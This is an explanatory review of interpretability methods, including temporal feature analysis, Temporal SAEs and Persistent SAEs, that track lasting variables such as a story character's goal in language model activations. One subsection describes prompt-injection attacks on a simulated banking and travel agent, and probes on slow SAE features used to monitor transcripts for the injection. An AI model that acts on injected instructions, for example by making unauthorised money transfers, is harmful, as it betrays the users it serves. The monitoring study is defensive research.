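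In the only causal experiment, the researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and generated a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. Language models can pick up the grid's layout from such a walk and predict which words may come next. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable code showed the layout clearly, while the SAEs and the new code recovered it only in part. The researchers then replaced part of the final activation with the representation of another word on the grid. When they used the predictable code, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position for four of the nine words, but the intervention failed for the other five. Using the new code worked for two of those four. This suggests that the language model can use some of what the predictable code captures.

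### What the predictable code contains

In the main experiments, the predictable code accounted for 74–81% of the size of the reconstruction, but on its own it explained only 11–17% of the variance, while the new code explained 64–66%. Both can be true because variance measures only how activations differ from their average. If one number in the activation alternates between 9 and 11, its average of 10 makes up about 99% of its squared size but explains none of its variance. Much of the predictable code may similarly describe what activations have in common rather than what distinguishes one passage from another.

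The division between the two codes also depends on training. When the researchers trained a version of TFA with only the predictable code, that code explained 29–40% of the variance, more than twice as much as it does in the full version, where both codes are trained to explain the same activations. Lubana and colleagues report that the new code sometimes came to dominate late in training. This happened often with Llama until they switched the new code from TopK to BatchTopK, and it still happened at a layer about 81% of the way through the model. A goal might therefore be missing from the predictable code because of how training divided the activations between the codes, even if earlier tokens contained the goal.

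The predictable code is also harder to interpret feature by feature. The new code's features resemble those of ordinary SAEs, with recognisable subjects such as optimism, universities and slang, whereas the predictable code can have thousands of active entries at once. Because these entries vary together, within a text they occupy the equivalent of only about 20 to 30 independent directions, compared with around 400 for the new code. These 20 to 30 directions might be easier to interpret than the individual entries, but someone would still have to work out what each one means.

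Luo and colleagues compared TFA with standard SAEs at the same dictionary size and number of training tokens. They measured overall reconstruction and how much variance each method explained using only the 20 largest entries at each token. They also scored how well short descriptions written by a language model predicted when each feature would be active, taking TFA's features from the new code.

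| | Variance explained | With the 20 largest entries | Description score | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 25 million |
| Pythia-160M, TFA | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1,086 million |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 76 million |
| Gemma-2-2B, TFA | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1,112 million |

TFA's attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Pythia-160M has, but TFA reconstructed the activations less accurately than the BatchTopK SAE. It also did worse than the researchers' own Persistent SAE, which learns how long each feature should last and explained 93% and 73% of the variance in the two models.

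This disagrees with Lubana and colleagues, who found TFA and standard SAEs about equally accurate on Gemma-2-2B. They trained TFA on twice as many tokens as Luo and colleagues, who used the TopK version, which had caused instability in Llama. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The test with the 20 largest entries also disadvantages TFA, because the predictable code spreads its information over many entries that vary together. This spread is still a drawback for a researcher who wants to inspect a few features at a time.

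The main limitation of TFA for tracking goals is that it can show when a passage changes but not what changed. A block in the similarity map might end because Mara changed her plan, the scene moved to the harbour or the text turned into dialogue. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to train a probe on the predictable code, using labelled examples. The probe would also have to determine whether a goal belonged to Mara or Tom, because TFA has no separate mechanism for binding goals to characters.

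As with a hidden Markov model, a successful probe might reflect information that the method itself carried forward. TFA's attention layer can copy Mara's goal from the first sentence into the predictable code at "old" in the radio sentence. If the language model's own activation at "old" lacks the goal, the copy increases the reconstruction error, so training discourages it, but a small error might go unnoticed. A researcher could check by probing that activation alone.

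## Training features to stay stable between neighbouring tokens: Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE (T-SAE) encodes each token separately, so unlike TFA, it can't copy a goal forward from earlier tokens. It differs from a standard SAE only in training, which rewards a preset group of features for staying similar between neighbouring tokens. The reasons for expecting these features to be meaningful come from vision research.

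### Slow feature analysis

An object may stay the same for several seconds, while the response of a single receptor in the retina changes with every small eye movement. Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, proposed a learning rule that uses this difference. After training on sequences of moving patterns, his network could recognise a pattern regardless of its position on the retina. Rolls and Milward (2000) used a rule of this kind, in which learning depends on a decaying trace of each cell's earlier activity. A cell that has just responded to an object therefore learns to respond to the next view of it too.

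Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned the idea into an optimisation problem. Given an input signal $x(t)$ with many components, the task is to find functions $g_1, g_2, \dots$ whose outputs $y_j(t) = g_j(x(t))$ change as slowly as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y_j^2 \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle y_j \rangle = 0, \quad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \quad \langle y_k y_j \rangle = 0 \text{ for } k < j.$$

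The dot stands for the rate of change and the angle brackets for an average over time. Without the constraints, the best output would be a constant, which never changes and contains no information. The first constraint requires a mean of zero, so a constant would have to be zero everywhere, and the second rules that out by requiring a variance of 1. The third constraint prevents one output from copying another.

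Each function also has to work from the input at a single moment. Otherwise it could average the signal over time, which *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)*, a page from Ruhr University Bochum, calls an easy but "useless" way to achieve slowness. The method has to find a combination of inputs that already changes slowly.

Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, explains why such a combination is likely to be meaningful. The environment changes slowly and the sensory signal quickly, so a slow feature extracted from the fast signal probably describes something in the environment. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which part of the environment the feature describes. Wiskott and Sejnowski found that the same network could learn to ignore an object's position, size or rotation, depending only on the training images. It did worse when it had to learn to ignore several of these at once.

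For text, we can replace the rate of change with the difference between neighbouring tokens. Suppose a feature is −1 for the first 100 tokens of a passage, while Mara wants to catch the ferry, and 1 for the next 100, after she decides to call her aunt. It changes by 2 once in 199 steps, so its average squared change is $4/199 \approx 0.02$. A feature that was −1 or 1 at random at each token would average 2, so the feature that tracks Mara's goal is slow by comparison. A gradual change would be slower still. Wiskott shows that the slowest signal the constraints allow over a fixed interval is half a cosine wave, which would average only about 0.00025 over 200 tokens.

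### High-level and low-level features

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of how people produce text. A speaker chooses each token $\tau_t$ on the basis of the text so far and two sets of hidden variables:

$$\tau_t = \phi(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{t-1}, h_t, l_t).$$

The high-level variables $h_t$ include the meaning of the text and the speaker's intent. The low-level variables $l_t$ concern the particular token, such as a word's grammatical gender. A language model that reads the text encodes both in its activation, $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$. Two assumptions then guide the design of the T-SAE:

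- **Temporal consistency.** The high-level variables are nearly the same at any two tokens of a sequence, $h_t \approx h_{t'}$.
- **Hierarchy.** The high-level variables alone give an approximation of the activation, $\|g(h_t, 0) - x_t\| \le \epsilon$, and the low-level variables supply what is missing.

Mara's goal doesn't quite fit this model. It changes partway through the story, so under the first assumption it isn't a high-level variable. In addition, the intent in the model belongs to the speaker, who here is the narrator, not Mara or Tom.

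The T-SAE has about 16,000 features. The first 20%, about 3,300, form the high-level group, and the other 80% form the low-level group. If $z_t$ lists the strengths of the high-level features and $f_t$ the strengths of all the features, there are two reconstruction losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \|x_t - W_H z_t - b\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \|x_t - W f_t - b\|^2.$$

Here $W_H$ contains only the high-level columns of the dictionary $W$, and $b$ is the decoder's bias. The first loss trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation on their own. The second trains all the features to reconstruct it together, so the low-level features learn what the high-level ones leave out. Matryoshka SAEs use the same nested design. Neither loss depends on the order of the tokens.

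### What the contrastive loss rewards

The third part of the training objective is a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of tokens. For each of $N$ passages in a batch, training uses two neighbouring tokens. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level strengths at the current token of passage $i$ and those at the previous token of passage $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log \frac{e^{S_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ij}}}.$$

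The first term compares the current token of one passage with $N$ previous tokens, one from each passage. It is small if the current token is more similar to the token that came just before it than to the tokens from other passages. The second term makes the same comparison in reverse, starting from the previous token. Bhalla and colleagues add this loss to the reconstruction losses with a weight of 1.

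Suppose a batch contains the ferry story and an exam question about herbicides. A travel feature is active at both tokens of the story, and a biology feature at both tokens of the question. The similarity is 1 within each text and 0 between them. The loss for each choice is $-\log\frac{e}{e+1} = 0.31$. Averaging over the two texts and adding the two terms gives a total loss of 0.63.

| High-level features | Similarity within a text | Similarity between texts | Loss |
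|---|---|---|---|
| Travel throughout the story, biology throughout the question | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus one equally strong feature active everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The same features active everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Different features at every token | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

Constant features score no better on the contrastive loss than features that change completely at every token, because neither kind helps to identify the true neighbour. The loss therefore discourages constant features, as the variance constraint does in slow feature analysis.

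Comparing each pair of neighbouring tokens with other passages helps in practice. Bhalla and colleagues tested a simpler loss on Pythia-160M that only penalised the squared difference between the two tokens' feature strengths. Probes limited to five features became 0.07 less accurate at identifying a text's subject and 0.10 less accurate at identifying which text a token came from, and the high-level features became less smooth.

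Those other passages also affect which features the loss rewards. If the herbicide question were replaced by a second story about a ferry, the travel feature would be active in both texts and would no longer help tell them apart. Training would instead favour features that distinguish the two stories, such as those for the author's style or the characters' names.

### Subject, source passage and part of speech

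Bhalla and colleagues tested their features on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to identify the question's subject, the question itself and each token's part of speech. Some probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 features. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE features were clearly better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAE features for identifying the subject and the question, and about as good for part of speech. Tests on encyclopedia articles and web text gave similar results.

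Of the first two tests, the source-question test is less informative about meaning. The probe has to learn to recognise each question from other tokens in the same question, so any peculiarity of wording or format that persists through the question would help.

The high-level group contained more information about subject and source than the low-level group, but information about parts of speech was spread about equally between them. The split therefore concentrates lasting information in the high-level group without removing grammar from it. Some high-level features even seem to respond to spelling, such as one labelled "words related to Colorado or colon".

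To measure smoothness, the researchers took each active feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the language model's activation at that step, and averaged the results over features. Lower scores mean smoother features. In Pythia-160M, the Temporal SAE's high-level group scored 0.09 and its low-level group 0.17, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the corresponding groups of a Matryoshka SAE. But over the whole dictionary, all the SAEs scored between 0.12 and 0.14 in both models, so training mainly sorted the features into a smoother group and a less smooth one.

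The T-SAEs were nearly as accurate as the other SAEs, explaining 94% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations and 75% in Gemma-2-2B's, within one percentage point of the others. A language model's descriptions of T-SAE features also predicted when the features would be active about as well as its descriptions of the other SAEs' features did.

### Features that outlast their passage

The active T-SAE features changed from one text to the next in the joined sequence that included Darwin's letter. They also did so in a sequence made from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, where a feature labelled "Worship and spiritual practices" became active in the Gita. The strongest Matryoshka features fluctuated from token to token and were active in all three texts.

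Some T-SAE features stayed active after the text they responded to had ended and another had begun. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains earlier context and that the T-SAE detects it. Because the T-SAE encodes one token at a time, whatever activates the feature must be present in the language model's activation for that token. But the feature could also be responding to something the two texts share. For example, a feature for formal prose might be active in both a letter by Darwin and an encyclopedia article, even if the model carried nothing over from the first to the second. Researchers could test this by running the language model on the second text with and without the first before it, and comparing the feature's activity.

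The same property would make a T-SAE useful for the radio sentence. If a feature for Mara's goal were active at "old", the activation there would have to contain the information that activated the feature.

### Steering with steadier features

Bhalla and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-2B with about 30 features from each of three SAEs: their T-SAE, their Matryoshka SAE and a publicly available one. Llama-3.3-70B graded how well each continuation matched the feature's label and how coherent it was, and the T-SAE gave the best combinations of the two. For example, at a high steering strength, its feature for medical case reports still produced a readable account of a 42-year-old smoker, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a long string of repeated digits.

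Steering usually strengthens a feature at every token, and the researchers point out that high-level T-SAE features are already active in this way in ordinary text. This is a plausible explanation, but the high-level features may not account for the whole result. Seven of the 29 T-SAE features in the published list, including those for vaccines and hope, are low-level by the paper's numbering. The researchers also acknowledge that the public SAE was at a disadvantage because its labels were more specific and therefore harder for a continuation to match.

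### One change of goal in 200 tokens

If Mara's story is 200 tokens long and her goal changes once, only one of the 199 neighbouring pairs crosses the change. Feature strengths are never negative, so the similarity $S_{ii}$ for that pair can fall from 1 to no lower than 0. Even if every high-level feature changed at once, each term of the loss would rise by only about 1 for that pair, or about 0.005 averaged over the passage. Training on neighbouring tokens therefore allows features that stay constant and then jump, even though the formal model assumes that high-level variables don't change.

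The cost rises if training compares tokens that are further apart. In another version, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the previous token with one chosen at random from the preceding 24. About 6% of the pairs in Mara's story would then cross the change, compared with 0.5% for neighbouring tokens. The researchers tested this version, and two other ways of splitting the features, with five-feature probes on Pythia-160M:

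| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a token up to 24 positions back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put 50% of features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put 10% of features in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

*Change in probe accuracy compared with the standard T-SAE.*

Comparing more distant tokens made it much easier to tell which question a token came from, but not what the question was about. The extra information was probably about other things that stay constant within a question, such as its format or recurring words. Comparing tokens farther apart could likewise produce features that identify Mara's story without representing what she wants.

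A low penalty for changing also doesn't by itself lead the T-SAE to represent the goal. Only about 20 features can be active per token on average, and a goal has to compete for them with all other lasting properties. Bhalla and colleagues found an unwanted lasting property when they used a T-SAE to compare chatbot replies that people had chosen or rejected. Some features that distinguished the two groups concerned crime or violence, as expected. Others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", were largely related to length, because the rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and the chosen ones 38.

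If the language model represents Mara's goal only where it is relevant, the T-SAE is even less likely to assign the goal to the high-level group. Suppose a goal feature is active only at 15 separate tokens where Mara acts or decides. It then switches on or off in 30 of the 199 pairs of neighbouring tokens, much as a part-of-speech feature would. The contrastive loss would discourage such a feature in the high-level group, so it would be better to look for it in the low-level group.

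The contrastive loss also doesn't specifically reward features for representing which character has which goal. If Mara and Tom swapped goals, the features for wanting to leave and wanting someone to stay would be just as steady and would distinguish the story from other passages just as well. A T-SAE might still learn separate features for "Mara wants to leave" and "Tom wants to leave" if the language model encoded them along different directions.

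Finally, a single split can't separate a topic that lasts for a whole document from a goal that lasts for a few sentences. Bhalla and colleagues suggest adding groups for books, paragraphs and sentences, although each would need more memory and computation. Goals would not fit neatly into any one group, because a character may pursue a goal for a sentence or for an entire book.

### A later re-test

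Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, again with 20% of the features in the high-level group. They then measured how much of each feature's signal remained at later tokens. The high-level and low-level groups did not differ clearly in this measure of persistence. The smoothness scores matched the original results for Gemma but were reversed for Pythia:

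| | Original, high-level | Original, low-level | Re-test, high-level | Re-test, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

*Smoothness; lower scores are smoother.*

The persistence result may partly reflect a mismatch between training and the test. The contrastive loss acts on the feature strengths that the encoder produces, whereas Luo and colleagues measured the activation's component along each feature's decoder direction. The two can behave differently because the encoder and decoder have separate weights. The directions of standard SAE features also persist well beyond a sentence in natural text, so the low-level features may have been fairly persistent too.

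The reversal on Pythia is harder to explain. A different way of calculating smoothness should have affected the Gemma results as well, and the reported spread of about 0.01 is much smaller than the gap between the groups. The high-level features in the new Pythia T-SAE may have activated more strongly. Suppose one feature stays at 10 for a whole passage and then switches off, while another flickers between 0 and 1 at every token. The largest change is 10 for the first and 1 for the second, so if the language model's activation changes by the same amount at each step, the flickering feature is scored as ten times smoother. The contrastive loss doesn't depend on this difference in scale because it uses cosine similarity. Comparing the typical feature strengths in the two groups would test this.

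Luo and colleagues also weighted the losses differently. They gave the high-level reconstruction loss a weight of 0.2 and the full reconstruction loss 0.8, while the original formula gives both a weight of 1. If the weight of the contrastive loss stayed the same, that loss should have had more influence over the high-level features, which makes the reversal more surprising.

In the re-test, the high-level group did follow the subject to some extent. In a sequence made from four MMLU subjects, its features in Gemma were more similar within a subject than across subjects, by 0.14 on average, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs showed almost no such difference. But being in the high-level group is only weak evidence of how long a feature lasts, so a researcher looking for Mara's goal would have to measure each feature's persistence. Luo and colleagues' own method, the Persistent SAE, learns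 a timescale for each feature during training.

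## Letting each feature learn how long it lasts: Persistent SAEs

To train a T-SAE, researchers have to decide in advance which features should change slowly. In the Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues, each feature has a state that fades from token to token, and training determines how fast, so researchers don't have to divide the features into groups beforehand.

### A fading state for each feature

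At each token, the encoder works like that of a BatchTopK SAE. It reads the current activation and selects about 20 features. The strength $a_j(t)$ of feature $j$ counts as new evidence for that feature, and the SAE mixes it into the feature's state:

$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(t) + \lambda_j\, h_j(t-1), \qquad \hat{x}_t = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, h(t).$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$ is the share of the old state that survives each step. Substituting the equation into itself gives

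$$h_j(t) = (1-\lambda_j) \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda_j^k\, a_j(t-k),$$

so the state is a weighted average of past evidence, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda_j$ per token. If every $\lambda_j$ were zero, the method would be an ordinary SAE. The decoder uses the state and not the evidence, and the training loss has no term that rewards slowness. A feature gets a high $\lambda_j$ only if carrying it forward helps to reconstruct later activations.

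Carrying a feature forward can help because the encoder selects so few features at each token. Suppose the activations contain a travel signal of strength 1 at every token. An ordinary SAE has to use one of its 20 or so places for the travel feature at each one. A Persistent SAE with $\lambda = 0.9$ can select that feature at every fourth token, with a strength of 4. The state then cycles through 1.16, 1.05, 0.94 and 0.85, and the place is free for another feature at the other three tokens.

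The coefficient therefore reflects how much carrying a feature forward improves reconstruction compared with detecting it again, so it doesn't directly measure how long a variable lasts. For example, a feature that the encoder detects at every token of a long passage could have a $\lambda$ near zero.

To get a feature's half-life, the number of tokens after which half of its state remains if no new evidence arrives, we solve $\lambda^n = 1/2$:

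$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Half-life | State left after 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 token | none |
| 0.9 | 7 tokens | almost none |
| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 77% |

Luo and colleagues capped $\lambda$ at 0.999, so every state eventually fades. At that cap, a feature's half-life is 693 tokens, almost three times the length of the 256-token training sequences. The feature would lose only 23% of its earliest evidence by the end of a sequence, so training could not test whether it should fade by half after 700 tokens or after 7,000. A state that starts at zero and receives constant evidence would also build up slowly, reaching only 23% of the evidence's strength in 256 tokens. Any half-life of several hundred tokens would be an extrapolation from these shorter sequences.

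### Mostly fast features and a small slow tail

The coefficients that Luo and colleagues report are much lower than the cap. In Pythia-160M, the median was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so at least 95% of the features lose more than half of their state by the next token. The slowest feature they name in Pythia, for ethnic diversity and discrimination, has a coefficient of 0.70 and a half-life of about 2 tokens. The slowest they name in Gemma-2-2B, for cosmology, has a coefficient of 0.918 and a half-life of about 8 tokens. They also list a Pythia feature for weather among the slow ones, though its coefficient is only 0.38.

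The learned coefficients are fairly stable. The median for Pythia ended up close to 0.14 whether the coefficients started at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Training on sequences of 512 tokens instead of 32 raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15 and the 95th percentile from 0.39 to 0.50. The short training sequences therefore don't explain why most features decay quickly, although they could still limit the few slowest ones. Larger models tended to have higher coefficients, with a median of 0.34 in Pythia-12B, but even in that model 95% of the features had half-lives under one and a half tokens.

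Learning a separate coefficient for each feature mainly affected the longest-lasting features. When all features had to share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, making the model close to an ordinary SAE.

In the comparison with TFA, the Persistent SAE explained about as much of the variance as a BatchTopK SAE, so the added state made almost no difference to reconstruction. This agrees with the finding that past features can correct less than 1% of an ordinary SAE's error.

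Slow features were harder than fast ones to explain from single tokens. Short descriptions written by a language model scored 0.84 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma at predicting the evidence for the slowest 1% of features, compared with 0.93 and 0.89 for the fastest half. Many fast features respond to one string, such as "function" in program code or "In" at the start of a sentence. The evidence for a slow feature may be spread over a paragraph, so a description based on individual tokens misses much of it.

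Slow features were also active more often at punctuation and conjunctions, after allowing for how common those tokens are. This fits the idea that models store information at punctuation. A simpler explanation may be that a comma has little content of its own for the SAE to reconstruct, so more of the features active there can represent the context.

To find out what the slow features represent together, Luo and colleagues joined equal-length segments of exam questions from five subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at every token. They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a token from a given subject higher for that subject than a token from another one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Gemma, the 164 slowest features gave an AUC of 0.80, almost as high as the 0.83 from all 16,384, while 164 random features gave 0.56. Ranking features by $\lambda$ did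 nearly as well as choosing them with the subject labels, so a researcher could use $\lambda$ to find topic features without labels.

### Monitoring an agent for injected instructions

An agent may read a prompt injection, a malicious instruction in text it retrieves, and act on it much later. A monitor that detects the injection only while the agent is reading it could miss the connection between the injection and the later action. Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features keep the signal of the injection for longer.

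The researchers used transcripts of a Llama-3.3-70B agent doing simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work, some of which contained an injection attack. They kept only the attacks that failed, because successful ones often end in an obviously malicious action, such as a money transfer, which would make them easy to detect. A separate model, Gemma-2-2B, then read the transcripts. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether a transcript contained an attack, its answers were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51.

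They trained a probe on Gemma's features at the last token of the injected text, or at the matching position in a harmless transcript, and tested the same probe up to 350 tokens later. Probes on the fast features and on ordinary SAEs were 94–97% accurate at the first position but fell towards chance further on, while the slow features remained informative.

For the steering test described earlier, the researchers turned each probe into a direction. They cut each transcript off at various distances after the injection, added the question about an attack, and steered Gemma at the last token of the question. The direction from the slow features shifted the answer towards "yes" at every distance, and by more than any other direction did. The directions from fast features and ordinary SAEs had almost no effect or shifted the answer towards "no". Luo and colleagues note that they changed the judgement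 of a model reading a transcript, and did not establish whether the same intervention would affect what the original agent does.

### Persistence that the method supplies

A Persistent SAE would produce steady signals even if the language model carried no information forward from earlier tokens. If the model's activations contained Mara's goal at "ferry" but at no later token, a feature with $\lambda = 0.99$ would still have 93% of its state seven tokens later. A smooth, lasting feature state is therefore not enough to show that the language model itself holds the variable.

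Results in the appendices confirm that the state is smooth because of the averaging. On a measure where lower is smoother, the slowest features in Gemma score 0.03 for their state but 0.26 for their evidence. The evidence for fast features scores 0.20, so the slow features' evidence is, if anything, less smooth. The state's sensitivity to subject matter also comes from the averaging. In a sequence of four sentences from different subjects, the slow features' states were more similar within a subject than across subjects by 0.57, while for their evidence the gap was only 0.03.

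Erratic evidence doesn't show that the language model dropped the topic. In the travel example, every activation contained the signal, but the SAE selected the feature at only one token in four. The state can also be continuous when the signal is missing from some activations.

Luo and colleagues' experiments address this in several ways. One is a comparison with simpler averaging, for which they took an already trained BatchTopK SAE for Gemma, left its encoder unchanged, and averaged its features over time with the same equation. In some versions all the features shared a fixed $\lambda$, and in another each feature learned its own.

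| Method | Variance explained | Subject AUC, 1% of features | Subject AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| With averaging, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| With averaging, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| With averaging, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| With averaging, learned $\lambda$ | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

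*The versions with averaging use a refitted decoder. The 1% are the slowest features where the method learns $\lambda$, and random ones otherwise.*

With all features available, plain averaging at $\lambda = 0.9$ identifies the subject better than the Persistent SAE does. Every row uses the same language model, so much of the success at tracking subjects can come from averaging alone. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses this effect by training an SAE on the average activation over a whole span, because features for concepts often appear at scattered positions in an ordinary SAE.

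The Persistent SAE concentrates the signal in a small number of features. It gets an AUC of 0.80 from 164 features while still reconstructing the activations well, and none of the simpler versions does both. The fixed-$\lambda$ versions had to use random features, which puts them at a disadvantage. The version with learned coefficients is a fairer comparison, although it learned them from fewer than a million tokens, while the Persistent SAE trained on about 500 million. The comparison supports learning features and timescales together, but it doesn't resolve the objection.

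The encoder selects about 20 features per token, but leftovers from earlier tokens bring the state to about 475 non-zero entries in Pythia and 560 in Gemma. To test whether the Persistent SAE reconstructs well only because it has so many entries, the researchers limited the decoder to the 20 largest. The variance explained fell just from 0.93 to 0.92 in Pythia and from 0.73 to 0.69 in Gemma. A BatchTopK SAE with the same restriction scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.72 in Gemma.

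So the method doesn't depend on many small leftovers. They also seem to match something in the activations, since including them improves the reconstruction slightly. But that improvement is an average over all features and all text. A leftover of 0.1 that matches nothing in the activation adds only about 0.01 to the squared error, so training would barely penalize the SAE for carrying one character's goal through a sentence where the language model no longer represented it.

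Steering bypasses the SAE's memory because the researchers added the direction to Gemma's own activation. The result is good evidence that the direction affects Gemma's answer, but weaker evidence that Gemma kept the signal for 350 tokens. They always added it at the end of the question, however long the transcript before it, so the direction might work equally well at every distance even if Gemma retained nothing. To test retention, researchers would have to remove the direction and see whether the answers changed.

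Luo and colleagues compared the learned coefficients with $R_j(\tau)$, which measures how long a feature's direction persists in the language model's activations and doesn't involve the state. Features with higher coefficients generally had more persistent directions, so the coefficients do reflect something about the language model. But each coefficient is a single number for all texts, so we can't use it to tell whether a signal persisted through a particular sentence.

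The half-lives also limit how much the method's memory can explain. With the highest coefficient the researchers name, 0.918, a feature keeps only 1.4% of its state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. To keep even a tenth for 350 tokens, it would need a coefficient of about 0.993. Unless the slow group in Gemma contains features with coefficients that high, the late signal in the monitoring study must come from evidence that arrived after the injection.

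Gemma's activations may have continued to represent the attack, which would be interesting. But the later text may also have differed, for example because the agent remarked on a suspicious instruction and declined to follow it. Keeping only failed attacks doesn't remove such remarks. Resetting every state to zero just after the injected text would show how much the SAE's memory contributes. The objection is thus most serious over short distances, such as the length of the radio sentence, and less serious over hundreds of tokens.

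### Fixed decay and a sudden change of goal

Suppose a Persistent SAE learned one feature for wanting to catch the ferry and another for wanting to call an aunt, both with $\lambda = 0.99$. Mara's decision stops the evidence for the first feature and starts equally strong evidence for the second. After $n$ tokens, the first feature's state has fallen to $0.99^n$ of its former value and the second's has risen to $1 - 0.99^n$.

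The ferry story ends about seven tokens after the cancellation, with the old goal still at 93% and the new one at 7%. The new goal would catch up only 69 tokens after Mara changes her mind, when the old goal's state has fallen by half. Until then, a researcher who took the stronger state as Mara's current goal would be wrong. With a coefficient of 0.918, the two states would cross after 8 tokens, but the ferry goal would also fade by almost half during the radio sentence unless the encoder detected new evidence there.

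The earlier example, where noisy scores average 0.5 for one goal and −0.5 for the other, shows the trade-off in using the sign of a fading average to decide between the goals.

| $\lambda$ | Error long after a change | Tokens before the average favours the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 0.99 | almost 0% | 69 |

The delay also does not depend on how clear the evidence is. If the scores were 10 and −10, the average would still take 69 tokens to change sign with $\lambda = 0.99$, because the old evidence would be stronger too. A hidden Markov model in the same example takes about eight tokens to switch when the evidence is weak and about two when the scores are 1 and −1.

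Language models may be closer to the second kind of system. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) trained small transformers on 40-step sequences in which the rule of motion changes once, between steps 15 and 25. The transformers' errors jumped at the change and then closely followed those of a Bayesian observer that weighs every possible change point. If a large model updates a character's goal in this way, a state with fixed decay will lag behind the model it is supposed to describe.

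Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no explicit reset and can't model interactions between features. In the ferry story, the word "cancelled" can't lower the state of the ferry goal. It can only add no new evidence for that goal, or activate another feature whose direction partly offsets the goal feature's in the reconstruction.

### States that respond to the text or to each other

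A gated recurrent unit, an older kind of recurrent network, replaces the fixed coefficient with one that the network recalculates at every token:

$$s_t = (1 - u_t) \odot s_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{s}_t.$$

Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is the proposed new content and $u_t$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the old state. A value near 0 keeps the old content and a value near 1 overwrites it. The Persistent SAE has the same form with $u_t$ fixed at $1 - \lambda$. A gated network could in principle keep Mara's goal through the radio sentence and replace it within a token or two of "decides".

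Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, put such a network on top of SAE features from two Gemma-3 models to track the topic of a chatbot's reply. They trained it, along with a convolutional network and a small transformer, on 7,000 artificial conversations with a topic label at every token. A quarter of the conversations with several topics changed topic without a connecting phrase. Inserting off-topic asides, removing topics or reordering sections lowered the scores by at most 5 points out of 100. This is encouraging, because an aside is similar to the radio sentence. But the networks learned from labels for seven fixed topics, such as healthcare and customer service, and couldn't discover a variable that nobody had labelled. They also have their own memories, so the objection to the Persistent SAE applies to them.

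Switching dynamical systems can jump between states without needing labels. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted them to activations at the ends of sentences in step-by-step reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next rose from 0.70 to 0.82 after training on reasoning, so the average run lengthened from about 3 sentences to about 6. In Qwen2.5-14B, this probability hardly changed.

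Harrasse and colleagues tested whether their method was creating the persistence. When they removed the part of their switching model that favours staying in a state, the results were almost the same. When they shuffled the sentences, persistence fell sharply and the switching model predicted the next activation worse than a single linear rule did. The persistence therefore depends on the order of the reasoning and doesn't come only from the fitting procedure. However, the states seem to be phases of reasoning, and the method can't locate a change within a sentence because it takes only one reading per sentence.

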